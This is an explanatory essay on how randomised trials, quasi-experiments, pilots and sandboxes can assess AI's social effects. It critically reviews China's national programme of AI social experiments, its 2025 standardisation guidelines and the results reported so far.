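# State-run field experiments on AI's social effects as evidence for safety governance

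## What a field experiment on AI's social effects is

A field experiment on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is a study that introduces an AI system into a real setting, such as a school, a clinic or a court, and compares what happens with and without it. It measures effects on people and institutions, such as whether pupils learn more, whether patients get the right treatment, or whether clerks lose skills or jobs. China runs a national programme of "AI social experiments", in which localities deploy AI applications, measure the effects and turn the results into standards and policy advice. Other governments run regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises the testing of a product for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. Universities, public agencies and AI companies run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the system. All of these could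 inform decisions about whether an AI system is safe enough to spread, alongside or instead of developers' pre-release tests.

The case for such studies is that a technology's social effects are hard to know before people use it and hard to reverse afterwards. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the "Collingridge dilemma" or "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. More diligent study at the start would not fully solve this because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects become evident only as people turn a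 technology into products, deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

An AI tutor is a program that sets and corrects exercises and answers pupils' questions. Before buying one, an education ministry can check whether it gets its algebra right. But the ministry would have to wait three years to learn whether pupils who have had the tutor that long stop asking their teachers for help, and by then the schools may have let their remedial staff go and rebuilt the timetable around the software.

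The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, describes two responses. The first is to anticipate harms better so that designers can avoid them. He thinks this is worth doing but limited, because surprises remain and because anticipation can draw attention to thrilling, improbable scenarios (his example is "grey goo", tiny self-replicating robots that consume the planet). The second is to introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and adjust. Collingridge himself recommended keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. A trial in sixty schools fits that advice because it produces experience of real use while most of the country can still choose something else.

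### Comparing schools with and without the tutor

Suppose the ministry gives the tutor to the schools that ask for it and finds a year later that their pupils have higher marks than pupils elsewhere. The effect it wants to know is the difference between a school's marks with the tutor and the same school's marks, in the same year, without it. Nobody can observe both. What the ministry has is a difference between two groups of schools, which is the sum of two quantities:

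observed difference = average effect of the tutor on the schools that have it + difference between the groups that would have existed anyway

The second quantity is selection bias. Schools that volunteer for new software probably have more enthusiastic head teachers and better broadband, so their pupils might have scored higher even without the tutor.

Random assignment addresses this problem by choosing the schools by lottery. If thirty of the sixty schools are drawn at random to get the tutor, schools with keen heads are equally likely to end up in either group, so the expected selection bias is zero. The thirty schools without the tutor are the control group. One group may still end up with better schools by chance, and statistical tests measure how large a difference such luck could plausibly produce.

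A lottery can also be the fairest way to share out something scarce. Donald Campbell made this argument about the Salk polio vaccine trials in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). There was not enough vaccine for every child, so most would have gone without it that year anyway, and choosing by chance let doctors learn whether it worked. A ministry that can afford only thirty licences is in a similar position.

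The lottery in this example draws whole schools rather than individual pupils, which is called cluster assignment. This suits an AI tutor because a teacher can hardly teach one lesson to half the class and another to the rest, and because pupils with the tutor would share its answers with pupils without it. Campbell observed that using many small units is better statistically, but that it is more realistic to use the units through which officials actually administer a policy, such as classrooms, schools or cities. A trial with sixty schools of 500 pupils includes 30,000 pupils, but those at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so it yields much less information than drawing 30,000 pupils separately would.

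If the ministry has already promised the tutor to everyone, it can run a stepped rollout, which Campbell called "staged innovation". Twenty schools start in September, twenty in January and twenty the following September, in random order. Schools still waiting for the tutor act as controls for those that have it. Every school eventually gets the tutor, which makes the design easier to defend politically. However, the comparison ends when the last group starts, a year after the first, so it can't detect an effect that takes three years to appear.

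Where no lottery is possible, researchers fall back on a quasi-experiment, a comparison of exposed and unexposed groups that chance did not form. The commonest version is difference-in-differences. Say that average marks in the schools with the tutor go from 58 to 66, while marks in the other schools go from 64 to 69. A comparison of the final marks alone makes the tutor look harmful, by 3 points. The tutor schools' own before-and-after record makes it look very good, with a gain of 8. Difference-in-differences subtracts the gain that the other schools made without the tutor:

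(66 − 58) − (69 − 64) = 3 points

This is the right answer only if both groups would have gained equally without the tutor. Campbell illustrated how that can fail with the effect of Latin lessons on English vocabulary. Pupils who take Latin may learn more English words in a year than their classmates, but perhaps they would have done so anyway. His remedy was to collect several years of figures from before and after the change, to see whether the two groups had been changing at the same rate.

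Campbell's best-known case shows how much the extra years matter. In 1955 traffic deaths in Connecticut reached a record 324, and the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff credited the policy with saving 40 lives. But a record year is usually followed by a less extreme one whatever a governor does, and the record had probably prompted the crackdown. Deaths in four comparable states also fell that year. Campbell still concluded that the policy had done some good, mainly because Connecticut's deaths kept falling faster than the other states' until 1959. A ministry that sends AI tutors to schools straight after their worst exam results would have the same problem measuring the tutors' effect, because many of those schools would have recovered without them.

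Campbell also described regression discontinuity, a design for programmes that must go to the neediest. If every school with an average below 50 gets the tutor and no other school does, then schools at 49 and 51 are nearly alike except for the tutor, so a sudden jump in later results at the cut-off is evidence of an effect. Officials have to apply the rule strictly, because quiet exceptions for deserving cases can produce a jump even if the tutor had no effect. The result holds only for schools near the cut-off.

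### Internal and external validity

A reader can question any of these results on internal validity (whether the tutor caused the difference in the schools studied) and, separately, on external validity (whether the finding applies to other schools, other versions of the tutor or other measures of success).

Campbell listed nine threats to internal validity. Some have already come up: selection, the pull of extreme values back towards the average, and groups growing at different rates. Another is a change in the measuring instrument. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty theft rose sharply because he had also reformed how crimes were recorded. An AI tutor that takes over marking homework could change grades just as sharply without changing how much pupils learn. Random assignment with a control group removes most of the nine threats, but if struggling pupils drop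 out of the tutor schools faster than out of the control schools, the groups stop being comparable even if the original assignment was fair.

A lottery does not protect against threats to external validity, several of which are acute for AI. Pupils and teachers may behave differently because they know that researchers are watching. This is called the "Hawthorne effect", after studies at the Hawthorne factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s, where investigators came to suspect that their own attention had raised workers' output. Schools that agree to join a trial may also differ from other schools. Campbell warned too that a treatment has many parts, and that people who repeat it elsewhere may leave out the part that caused the effect. An AI tutor can change even during the original trial, since the supplier may replace the underlying model halfway through the year. For such reasons, Campbell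 thought that social scientists need repeated experiments even more than physicists do.

One partial defence is to test more than one version at once. *A Conceptual Framework of Educational Social Experiment under Artificial Intelligence*, by Sun, Lan and colleagues, summarises a 2020 field experiment on essay-writing in which Ferman, Lima and Riva did this. Some pupils got grades and feedback from software alone, while others got the software plus human graders. Essay marks improved significantly in both groups, and the graders added no further gain. If the experiment had tested only the combined version, it could not have shown whether the software or the graders caused the improvement.

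### Demonstrations, pilots, sandboxes and trials

Officials use the word "experiment" for several activities that support quite different conclusions. One is the demonstration project, which might put an AI tutor in a well-equipped school with willing staff and show that it can work there. That is useful to know about a new technology, but it provides no evidence about what the pupils would have learned without the tutor, and hardly any about how well the tutor would work in ordinary schools.

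A policy pilot is a trial programme that the government means to extend if it goes well. The ministry learns whether teachers can log in, what the licences cost and which complaints arrive first. It usually learns little about the programme's effects because, as Campbell pointed out in 1969, the people in charge keep records only on the places that have the programme. He proposed letting the usual lobbying decide which areas are eligible, holding a public lottery between the two areas in each matched pair, and gathering the same data in the losing areas. The American fluoridation studies had come close to this. Dentists examined children's teeth in Oak Park year after year as a comparison for Evanston, which added fluoride to its water.

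Campbell was also sarcastic about the evidence administrators use when a pilot has no controls. Those who cannot risk a bad result collect grateful testimonials from participants, or compare people who finished the programme with people who dropped out, which mostly measures conscientiousness. Software makes the second method very easy. A chart showing that pupils who used the tutor every day outscored those who gave up in October is close to worthless as evidence, though it looks convincing.

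In a regulatory sandbox, the tutor's supplier would test it under a regulator's supervision, perhaps with an exemption from some rule on pupils' data. The test can show whether the product can meet the rules, whether the rules make sense for it, and what went wrong among the users who took part. Without a comparison group, it cannot show how much of this the tutor caused. A randomised trial can estimate that, but only for the outcomes researchers chose to measure and the period in which they measured them.

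The categories overlap, since a ministry can run a randomised trial inside a pilot or a sandbox. The inferences a study supports depend on whether it has a comparison and how that comparison came about.

### Two meanings of "social experiment"

The textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) opens with a dictionary entry for "experiment" that includes a test under controlled conditions and, more loosely, an innovative act. Social scientists have built a tradition on each of these meanings.

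In the tradition of controlled comparison, an experiment is research in which someone manipulates one thing and observes the effect on another, roughly as Campbell and Stanley defined it in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. The tradition grew out of psychology and education, and an experimental sociology based on it was well established by the 1930s, according to the history *Experimentation and social interventions*. Campbell's 1969 article urged governments to adopt this approach. Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States ran the income maintenance experiments, which tested guaranteed minimum incomes for families, using random assignment or at least a comparison group where possible. A federal experiment tested housing allowances during the same period.

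The other tradition is older. Gross and Krohn (2005), in *Society as experiment*, trace it to sociologists in Chicago in the 1890s, who regarded their fast-growing city as a laboratory, though no scientist controlled its conditions from outside. Albion Small, the department's first professor, later said that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly have theirs arranged for them. Small even called all life experimentation, and Gross and Krohn admit that the word no longer distinguishes anything when used so broadly. In 1932, the British reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb made the more practical complaint that although social experiments happen constantly, most happen in secrecy and yield "nothing to science".

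Sociologists in Germany extended this idea to technology. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, Weingart and Krohn (1987) applied it to atomic energy in *Nuclear Power as a Social Experiment*. In *Society as a laboratory*, Krohn and Weyer (1994) argued that a theory of reactor safety is a theory about accidents, so its real tests are the events it exists to prevent. For example, in 1975 a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The major American safety study of the previous year had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. When engineers later included this possibility in simulations, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors. Krohn and Weyer called a social change an experiment only if it had hypotheses, some controlled variation with arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised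 research process. They preferred to describe change without organised research as hazardous evolutionary change.

Van de Poel's framework is the fullest account of what would make a monitored introduction responsible. He regards any technology with little operating experience as already a social experiment. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) gives the example of the smartphone, which reached the public without anything like the decade of trials a new cancer drug would have needed. Van de Poel sets sixteen conditions, derived from the ethics of medical research. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should then scale up deliberately, monitor, contain harm and be able and willing to stop. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and the people in it should be able to influence it and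 to withdraw. He does not require each person's informed consent, partly because that would let any individual veto a collective project and partly because nobody can inform people about unknown risks.

Van de Poel's sixteen conditions do not include a control group. He draws on the ethics of drug trials but deliberately leaves out their method, because he is describing learning by trial and error while a technology is already being introduced, which he contrasts with testing hypotheses. The philosopher Kroes objects that a drug trial and the introduction of a technology into society are different kinds of experiment, because it is doubtful that the experimenter can control the system when that system is society itself. Kroes adds that any argument about consent has to account for this difference.

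The choice between monitoring and a controlled comparison also affects which harms a study can find. Monitoring can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to list, like the candle at Browns Ferry, but it is poor at showing what caused a harm that is common anyway. If pupils grow more anxious in the year their school adopts the AI tutor, and teenagers everywhere are growing more anxious, monitoring the tutor schools can't show whether the software is to blame. A controlled comparison can, provided that somebody decided beforehand to measure anxiety.

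Writers on AI use both meanings. Sun and colleagues write in a single paragraph that a social experiment introduces a political, economic or technological factor into real society and that it randomly assigns participants to experimental and control groups. Chinese government guidance from 2020 on local AI pilot zones lists technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments as three separate activities. Yet the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base's *Smart Education Newsletter* (2022), published under China's Ministry of Education, includes among its cases of social experiments both an American mathematics course built on tutoring software and Sweden's reform of its whole compulsory school system between 1949 and 1962. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name "social experiment" alone whether a study had a control group.

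## China's national programme of AI social experiments

China's programme of AI social experiments began as a proposal from academics. Su Jun, a professor of public management at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Huang Cui of Zhejiang University argued for it in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* in December 2019. They wrote that AI was only starting to be used and had not yet produced "lock-in effects", so there was still time to learn how it affects people and to steer it. They warned of mass unemployment, more unequal wealth, a deeper digital divide, a stagnant culture and AI that escapes human control.

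Su and Huang's reasoning is close to Collingridge's, but they are more hopeful about the remedy. Researchers would start with small trials. For example, a city might put an AI system into a few clinics, where doctors, sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists would study its effects for years. They would learn which problems the system causes while it still affects few people. Officials would then turn the findings into technical standards and rules on data and on who is responsible for an algorithm's mistakes, so that the experiments would change the technology as well as the policy. Su and Huang hope this would balance market institutions that favour risk-taking with institutions that favour safety.

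This is a strong argument, particularly for a government that can choose where a system is introduced first and write what it learns into national standards. Researchers elsewhere often have to recruit hospitals one at a time and then hope that somebody in government reads the results. China also gives researchers plenty to study, with nearly 1.4 billion people and, as Su and Huang point out, a huge demand for AI. But a small start may not be enough, because some effects, such as mass unemployment, might not show up at all in a few clinics.

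Su and Huang cite the Hawthorne factory studies as a precedent because American researchers used them to find out how industrial work was changing people. The precedent is awkward because the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour when they know they are being studied, is named after the same studies.

In a more recent book, *Intelligent Society Research*, the programme's founders add a political argument. They expect the usual bureaucratic methods, such as issuing commands and checking compliance, to fail with AI, and they think international declarations on AI have little binding force. They propose "experimentalist governance" instead, in which ordinary people and local officials try things, draw lessons and adjust. They also praise social experiments for producing robust conclusions about cause and effect. However, experimentalist governance does not always produce such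 conclusions. If a village tries an AI system for settling disputes, dislikes it and drops it, it has practised experimentalist governance without estimating the system's effects.

### From an appeal to 92 experimental bases

In the spring of 2019, Su and nine other scholars published an appeal to conduct AI social experiments and "explore a Chinese path" for governing the intelligent society, their term for a society where AI is used everywhere. Tsinghua founded an Institute for Intelligent Society Governance the same year. The government took up the idea in August 2019, when the Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidance for its AI pilot zones, cities that try out AI technologies and policies before the rest of the country. The ministry revised the guidance in September 2020. For the zones' social experiments, it asked for long-running, interdisciplinary research that continuously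 observes AI's effects on individuals, organisations and society.

Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei had pilot zones by the end of October 2019, according to Huanqiu's *2019 Beijing Zhiyuan Conference Opens in Beijing* (2019). Tianjin launched its social experiments in August 2020 at a seminar described in Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* (2020). By then Su was leading the national expert group on these experiments. Gong Ke, president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, urged participants to define the work as a "scientific experiment" and follow a scientific plan.

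In April 2021 Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, published its municipal government office's *Implementation Plan for Building the Suzhou National New Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2021). The plan promises "long-cycle" social experiments and describes three digital projects: a single platform for managing the city, pooled government data for matching services to residents' needs, and one-stop public services online. Officials were to judge the projects by government efficiency and residents' satisfaction. The plan has no comparison group and names no harm to measure, so it describes a rollout rather than an experiment, although officials may have measured more than they planned to. It also sets targets for industry, including more than 1,000 AI companies in the city by 2023.

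The programme took its present form in September 2021, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator), the Ministry of Education, the National Development and Reform Commission and other bodies named 92 experimental bases. Ten are "comprehensive" and 82 are "specialised", each devoted to a particular field. The administration listed the fields as education, health, elderly care, community governance, urban management, environmental governance and sport at a session it organised at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in 2022. The bases are meant to study scientifically how an AI-based society works and to create models of AI governance that speed up the building of a digital society. Because localities are expected to produce models for others to copy, they have a reason to prefer favourable results.

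Three months later, the programme became part of national planning. The *14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatisation* (2021), which sets out how China plans to spread digital technology by 2025, includes a project of AI experiments in medicine, city management, elderly care, environmental governance, education and disaster prevention. It also provides for a research platform where scientists can use large amounts of data to simulate social changes.

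Companies also take part in the research. In 2023 Tsinghua set up a joint institute with Range Group, which runs data centres for the AI industry. Su and the company's Zhou Chaolan compiled a book of ten cases from the programme and presented it at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. Digital Watch's record of that session, *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025), still gives the number of bases as 92.

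### The procedure in the 2025 guidelines

On 10 June 2025, the cyberspace regulator and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees standards, published a common procedure for the experiments in the *Guidelines for Standardization of Intelligent Social Development and Governance*. *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the procedure's phases as organised implementation, scientific measurement and comprehensive feedback. Local governments, ministries, research institutes and companies may refer to the guidelines, but they are not binding.

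Suppose a city wants to try an AI tutor under these guidelines. It first picks a technology and a setting that are typical of some pressing problem. It can use schools that already have the tutor or equip new ones, though the guidelines advise against new settings that duplicate old ones. Using schools that already have the tutor saves money but limits the research, because nobody can test the pupils as they were before it arrived.

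The city then brings together three parties. The user, here the schools, provides the setting. The researchers must know the subject and have experience of making policy on it. The technology supplier builds what the experiment needs. All three design the experiment together and arrange the site, the money and the data, so the supplier helps decide how to judge its own product. Tong Lili, an education researcher whose article appears in the same collection as Su and Huang's, argued that an independent third party should organise the experiment, which the guidelines do not require.

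The three parties must also plan for ethical risks, with a warning system, an emergency plan and any "necessary" ethics review. The guidelines' example of an ethical problem is unfairness to vulnerable people when researchers sample participants and assign them to groups. The document's more general principles require that users know they are dealing with AI, understand its limits and have a simple way to opt out. These requirements overlap with van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment, but the guidelines do not specify who carries out the ethics review or how much harm should end an experiment.

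Next, the researchers choose which effects matter and decide how to measure each one. They might measure an effect on how an organisation works by the number of changes to its departments, and an effect on people's movements by their means of transport. They then choose a suitable type of experiment, draw a sample by accepted methods and "scientifically" set up an experimental group and a control group. They can collect data through observation, questionnaires and large-scale digital records, and analyse it with or without statistics.

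The control group is an improvement on Suzhou's plan, but the guidelines set no minimum number of participants or duration, so a six-week trial in two classrooms could satisfy them. Yet Su was still calling for "long-period, multidisciplinary, and wide-field" experiments at the 2022 Internet Governance Forum.

In the last stage, the three parties weigh the results together with technical prospects, public acceptance and local economic and cultural conditions, then produce technical standards, specifications and policy advice. They also assess the experiment itself, including how well they built the setting, prevented risks, carried out the plan and used the results. They report the results to "relevant parties" but have no duty to publish them. Permission to sell or release a product does not depend on the outcome. If the tutor turned out to harm pupils, the experiment would lead to advice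 saying so, and some other authority would have to act on it.

Standards are the main way for a local result to reach the rest of the country. The guidelines outline a system of standards for nine fields of application, from healthcare to courts, and link this work to the government's policy of building a unified national market. A standard based on a sound experiment could protect pupils in thousands of schools that never took part, but if the tutor only seemed to work because the city tried it in its best schools, a standard would spread that mistake just as widely. The planned system includes standards for the methods of AI social experiments and for ethics review, so officials could still settle some of what the 2025 text leaves open.

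### What the experiments measure

The guidelines sort AI's effects into three levels and suggest indicators for each.

| Level | Examples of settings | Examples of possible effects | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Self-driving cars, smart homes, automated customer service | Changes in feelings of safety, social ties and employment; gaming addiction and overspending | Frequency of app use, willingness to use, interests and movements; surveys of perceived risk, acceptance of the technology, happiness and sense of security |
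| Organisation or industry | Education, healthcare, finance | Changes in workflows, duties and management | Sales, production efficiency and quality control; company strategy, speed of response and coordination |
| Society | Digital government, smart cities, digital villages, emergency management | Changes in public opinion, economic security and village governance | Speed of government response, economic growth and energy saving; evenness of public services and satisfaction with them |

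Harm is easier to find among the possible effects than among the indicators. The indicators that come closest to measuring it are surveys of perceived risk and sense of security. Most of the others measure efficiency, acceptance or satisfaction. None is a count of wrong diagnoses, accidents, data leaks or people whom a system wrongly refused a benefit. The lists are only examples, so researchers can add such counts, but the examples show what officials had in mind.

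Frequency of use is a particularly ambiguous measure. The guidelines mention gaming addiction as a possible effect and frequency of app use as an indicator. If pupils spend three hours a day with an AI companion, the product could be popular, addictive, or both. A researcher needs another measure, such as sleep or school attendance, to tell which.

Satisfaction can reveal harm when it falls, but an average can also hide it. Imagine that a city automates its decisions on welfare payments and asks residents to rate the service out of ten. For 95 residents in every 100 the service gets a little faster, and their ratings go up by one point. The other five wrongly lose their payments, and their ratings go down by nine. The average change is

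(95 × 1 − 5 × 9) / 100 = +0.5 points

so the city would record an improvement. Somebody would have to look at the five separately.

One of the guidelines' examples for organisations compares online sales before and after a company adopts a recommendation algorithm. It has no comparison group of similar sellers without the algorithm. Governor Ribicoff's claim about Connecticut's traffic deaths also lacked a comparison group.

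In the informatisation plan, the emphasis on AI's harms and benefits varies by field. The medical experiments are to study how AI affects doctors and patients, and how its use in disease control affects privacy and ethics. The environmental experiments are to cover privacy and data security. For city management, the plan lists administrative efficiency, city operations, traffic and residents' satisfaction, but no harms. The elderly care experiments are to look for a correlation between AI and old people's happiness, which could easily arise because healthier or richer people get the technology first. The harms in the disaster experiments are those of floods and industrial accidents, which AI is meant to help prevent alongside satellites, video surveillance and sensor networks.

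The education experiments have the vaguest official aims, which are to study AI's influence on teaching, pupils and society. In another article in the same collection, Wu Di, a professor at Central China Normal University, suggested asking more specifically whether AI in the classroom affects teenagers' social lives, especially their ability to empathise with others, and whether it widens the digital divide. The outline of future standards in the 2025 guidelines also names specific harms, including internet addiction in young people, structural unemployment and new economic inequality. These harms are closer to the fears that Su and Huang began with, which data on sales and response times could not confirm or dismiss.

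### Exposure and random assignment

The guidelines call for experimental and control groups but don't specify how to assign participants to them. Random assignment would meet this requirement, but so would giving an AI tutor to schools that volunteer and using the remaining schools as controls.

The founders' definition of a social experiment may explain this looseness. In their 2019 article, Su and Huang described it as research on people and organisations in real settings, where a social or political process or a change in technology creates conditions close to those of an ideal experiment. Researchers then use these conditions to study a social science question. Under this definition, researchers need not distribute the AI themselves. They can run a quasi-experiment, in which AI reaches some places and not others and they compare people who have had contact with it with people who have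 not.

Random sampling can make such a study look more like a randomised trial than it is. The researchers choose at random whom to measure, but not who gets the AI, so the people who get it may already differ from those who don't.

For example, suppose that a province installs an AI diagnostic assistant in its best hospitals. Without it, doctors there would misdiagnose 8% of patients. The assistant makes them careless, and the rate goes up to 10%. In the province's other hospitals the rate is 14%. Researchers draw perfectly random samples of patients from both groups of hospitals and find:

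10% − 14% = −4 percentage points

The assistant raises the error rate by 2 points, but it appears to lower it by 4 because the hospitals using it already had a rate 6 points lower than the others. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Assigning the assistant by lottery among all the province's hospitals could have revealed the harm.

Researchers in the programme know about randomisation. Tong lists it, along with replication and control over the intervention, as one of the three basic elements of an experiment identified by the statistician Ronald Fisher. But she also counts China's move to remote teaching in early 2020 as a social experiment. Covid-19 had closed the country's 530,000 schools, and about 280 million students studied at home. The closures affected practically everyone, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Her worked example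 of an AI experiment is a three-month test of 100 educational apps, in which testers scored how well the software worked.

A reasonable defence of the broader definition is that random assignment isn't always practical. A city has only one traffic system, so researchers can't assign half its drivers to an AI-run version. Some effects also develop so slowly that officials won't withhold the technology from a control group until they appear. In such cases, a careful comparison with similar cities, using several years of data from before the change, may be the best evidence available. This defence doesn't apply to tutoring software, diagnostic assistants or devices for elderly people, which a ministry could distribute by lottery among schools, clinics or care homes.

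China's network of bases would make a stepped rollout easier to run than in most countries, because the sites already exist and a regulator can coordinate them. The Ministry of Education, for example, could ask its education bases to adopt the same AI tutor at staggered times and to collect the same data throughout. The guidelines neither require nor rule out such a design.

### Over 2,000 scenarios and about 30,000 participants

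At the June 2025 session, Su said that in 2021 the government had launched a nationwide "artificial intelligence application program" with 92 bases, more than 2,000 application scenarios and about 30,000 participants, according to Digital Watch. These figures are large for a research programme, but it is hard to know what they count.

An "application scenario" is a use of AI in a particular setting, such as a chatbot in a tax office or cameras that detect falls in a care home. A scenario need not be an experiment. Su did not say how many of the 2,000 scenarios had a control group, or whether the same app used in ten villages counts as one scenario or ten.

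"Participants" could mean people who used the AI, people whom researchers measured, or the officials, researchers and engineers who ran the projects. The figures average about 22 scenarios per base and 15 participants per scenario. Fifteen is far too few to include everyone whom a city platform or a school system affects. If it were the number of people whom researchers measured, a typical scenario would compare seven or eight people who had the AI with seven or eight who did not, which is enough to detect only very large effects. Fifteen would be a plausible number of staff for a project. But the average may well mislead, since a few big studies could account for most of the 30,000.

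To judge what the programme can detect, a reader would need to know how many scenarios had a comparison group, how researchers formed those groups, how many people they measured and for how long.

### Ethics review and the 2026 pilot

Chinese philosophers of technology have raised a different concern about what the experiments do to the people in them. Yu Xue and Li Lun (2023), in *Ethical Concerns on Social Experiments of Artificial Intelligence*, accept the founders' main argument that AI's risks are hard to foresee, so it makes sense to introduce it in part of society and watch closely. But they point out that an experiment meant to solve AI's ethical problems has ethical problems of its own. It can invade people's privacy, deceive them, or give the experimenters "dirty hands", the philosophers' term for doing wrong for the sake of a greater good.

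It is also unclear who is responsible if the diagnostic assistant harms a patient during an experiment. The hospital can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the researchers' design, and the researchers can point out that the hospital's doctors made the final decision. Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024), in *Intelligence Social Experiments*, call this a "responsibility gap" and distinguish several forms of it, including gaps in guilt and in moral accountability. They consider closing the gap urgent because the experiments are supposed to inform the rules on responsibility for AI in general. The 2025 guidelines help by asking the three parties to divide their tasks clearly, but they do not settle who compensates the patient.

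In 2026 China began a pilot programme to find practical ways to run AI ethics reviews and related services. China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026) excerpts a May interview about it with Zeng Tieyong, a mathematician at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University. The programme starts in provinces and equivalent regions where the state has already set up zones for trying out AI in industry, so its locations depend on those zones rather than on the 92 experimental bases. Zeng expects it to produce methods that the rest of the country can copy. He mentions privacy breaches, financial security and unclear responsibility for algorithms among the risks, and hopes clear limits will leave companies room to innovate.

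The pilot could supply reviewers for the experiments, since the guidelines call for ethics review without saying who should do it. A reviewer can reject a plan to hide the AI from patients before anyone gets hurt, but cannot tell from the plan whether the diagnostic assistant will make doctors careless, which the experiment is meant to find out. The reviewer can also ask how the hospitals will decide which patients get the assistant. Medical ethics committees routinely ask such questions, because a study too weak to produce a clear answer exposes people to risk for nothing.

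## What China's experiments have reported and how far to trust them

Tong Lili's three-month test of 100 educational apps, published in 2022, combined user trials with automated checks by professional testers. Users tried the apps at a primary school in Guangzhou and a secondary school in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. The testing was "black-box", meaning that nobody looked at the code. The team scored the apps on 18 items covering teaching logic, performance under heavy use and interfaces.

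The Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base reprinted the findings, some of which were unfavourable. Some companies showed little awareness of the need to protect personal information and risked losing control of data passed to outsiders. Apps still crashed or came bundled with plug-ins, but they were good at matching exercises to a pupil's mistakes and had fewer links to advertising than earlier in the year.

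A ministry could act on the privacy findings without a control group, because showing that an app sends children's data to an outside server requires no comparison. But the experiment was supposed to explore whether apps lighten pupils' workload and make learning more efficient. That required a comparison with similar pupils who didn't use the apps, and nobody made one. The team concluded that the apps did not obviously violate educational principles, but this is a judgement about the software and can't show how three months of use affected the children.

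### School projects, success stories and a writing contest

The same newsletter describes several other projects in schools.

| Project | Sample | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly checks of educational apps, 2016–2022 | About 150 widely used apps a year | Earlier years | Links to advertising fell by more than 30% on average |
| Monitoring and support for teachers who use AI tools, 2019–2021 | 1,800 lessons in 20 schools | Teachers without the support | Teachers used the tools more sensibly; teachers and parents were protective of children's data |
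| Digital training for head teachers, 2018–2022 | 5,039 heads from 4,517 schools | None | 81% said they had a clear path to digitising their school |
| Homework in classical Chinese marked by speech recognition | Pupils at a Shanghai secondary school | Before and after | Pupils read aloud better and knew more |

The fall in advertising is the easiest of these results to check, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers attribute it to the feedback they gave companies and government, but the Ministry of Education and seven other departments began their own campaign to clean up educational apps in August 2019, which could also have caused it. The comparison of lessons used a random sample, which is not the same as random assignment.

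The programme's founders, Su Jun and Huang Cui, asked for more than this in a 2020 paper with their colleague Wei Yuming, which the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base also reprinted. They called for control groups, random assignment, ethics review and standardised data that different regions could share. The newsletter's reviewers doubt the results of a South Korean experiment with "flipped classrooms", where pupils study the material before the lesson, because every pupil took part, leaving no comparison group, and a television crew filmed it all. The head teachers' training had no comparison group either.

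In June 2025, Su and Zhou Chaolan presented *The China Stories of Intelligent Society Development and Governance*, a book of ten cases. Su said it came from his team's first study in several cities, including Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The stories include fairer education in remote mountain areas, safer workplaces and public health, and he valued them because ordinary people had created them. According to the transcript on Digital Watch, he did not mention a sample size or a control group for any of them. He described misinformation, polarisation and threats to privacy as dangers of the age, but presented the ten cases as improvements.

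One speaker at the session, Dou Guimei, is both principal of Tsinghua University Primary School and co-director of Tsinghua's experimental base. She described the school's data platform, solar power and smart sports field, and a proposal for low-carbon campuses that the school had sent to more than 10,000 pupils around the world. The number of recipients measures activity rather than effect, which could be measured by comparing the electricity the school saved with savings at similar schools. The most concrete account of harm came from an Egyptian engineering professor, Ahmed Elsabbagh, who said students at his university were very clever at using AI to cheat.

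In September 2025 East China Normal University in Shanghai launched an experiment in the form of a writing contest. It invited papers on education that had an AI system as first author and people as collaborators and gatekeepers. The university's call for papers, *AI as the Lead Author* (2025), gave the aims as exploring AI-driven research in the humanities and social sciences and addressing the ethical questions it raises. The contest drew 724 valid entries in half a year. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, report that AI was good at suggesting ideas, processing information and polishing text. They also found invented references, hollow logic, a lack of originality and ethical risks.

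The contest came closer than the school projects to measuring a harm. Its rules disqualified any paper with a false reference, so the share of papers that failed this check would be a harm rate. But all entrants had to use AI, and without a comparison set of papers written without AI, nobody can tell how many of the faults were due to AI. The entrants were also volunteers, who are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most academics.

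Two of the favourable conclusions need similar care. Zhang and colleagues conclude that efficient use of AI significantly increases a paper's academic contribution. The contest's marking scheme gave up to 20 points out of 100 for academic contribution and up to 18 for efficient use of AI. If the conclusion rests on those marks, it may partly reflect reviewers giving papers they liked higher marks on both. Zhang and colleagues also consider AI reviewing reliable. Six language models ranked the entries, and one paper came in the top ten on all six lists. But agreement among the models doesn't show that their rankings are right, and Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of disagreement between reviewers, with scores of 35 and 81.

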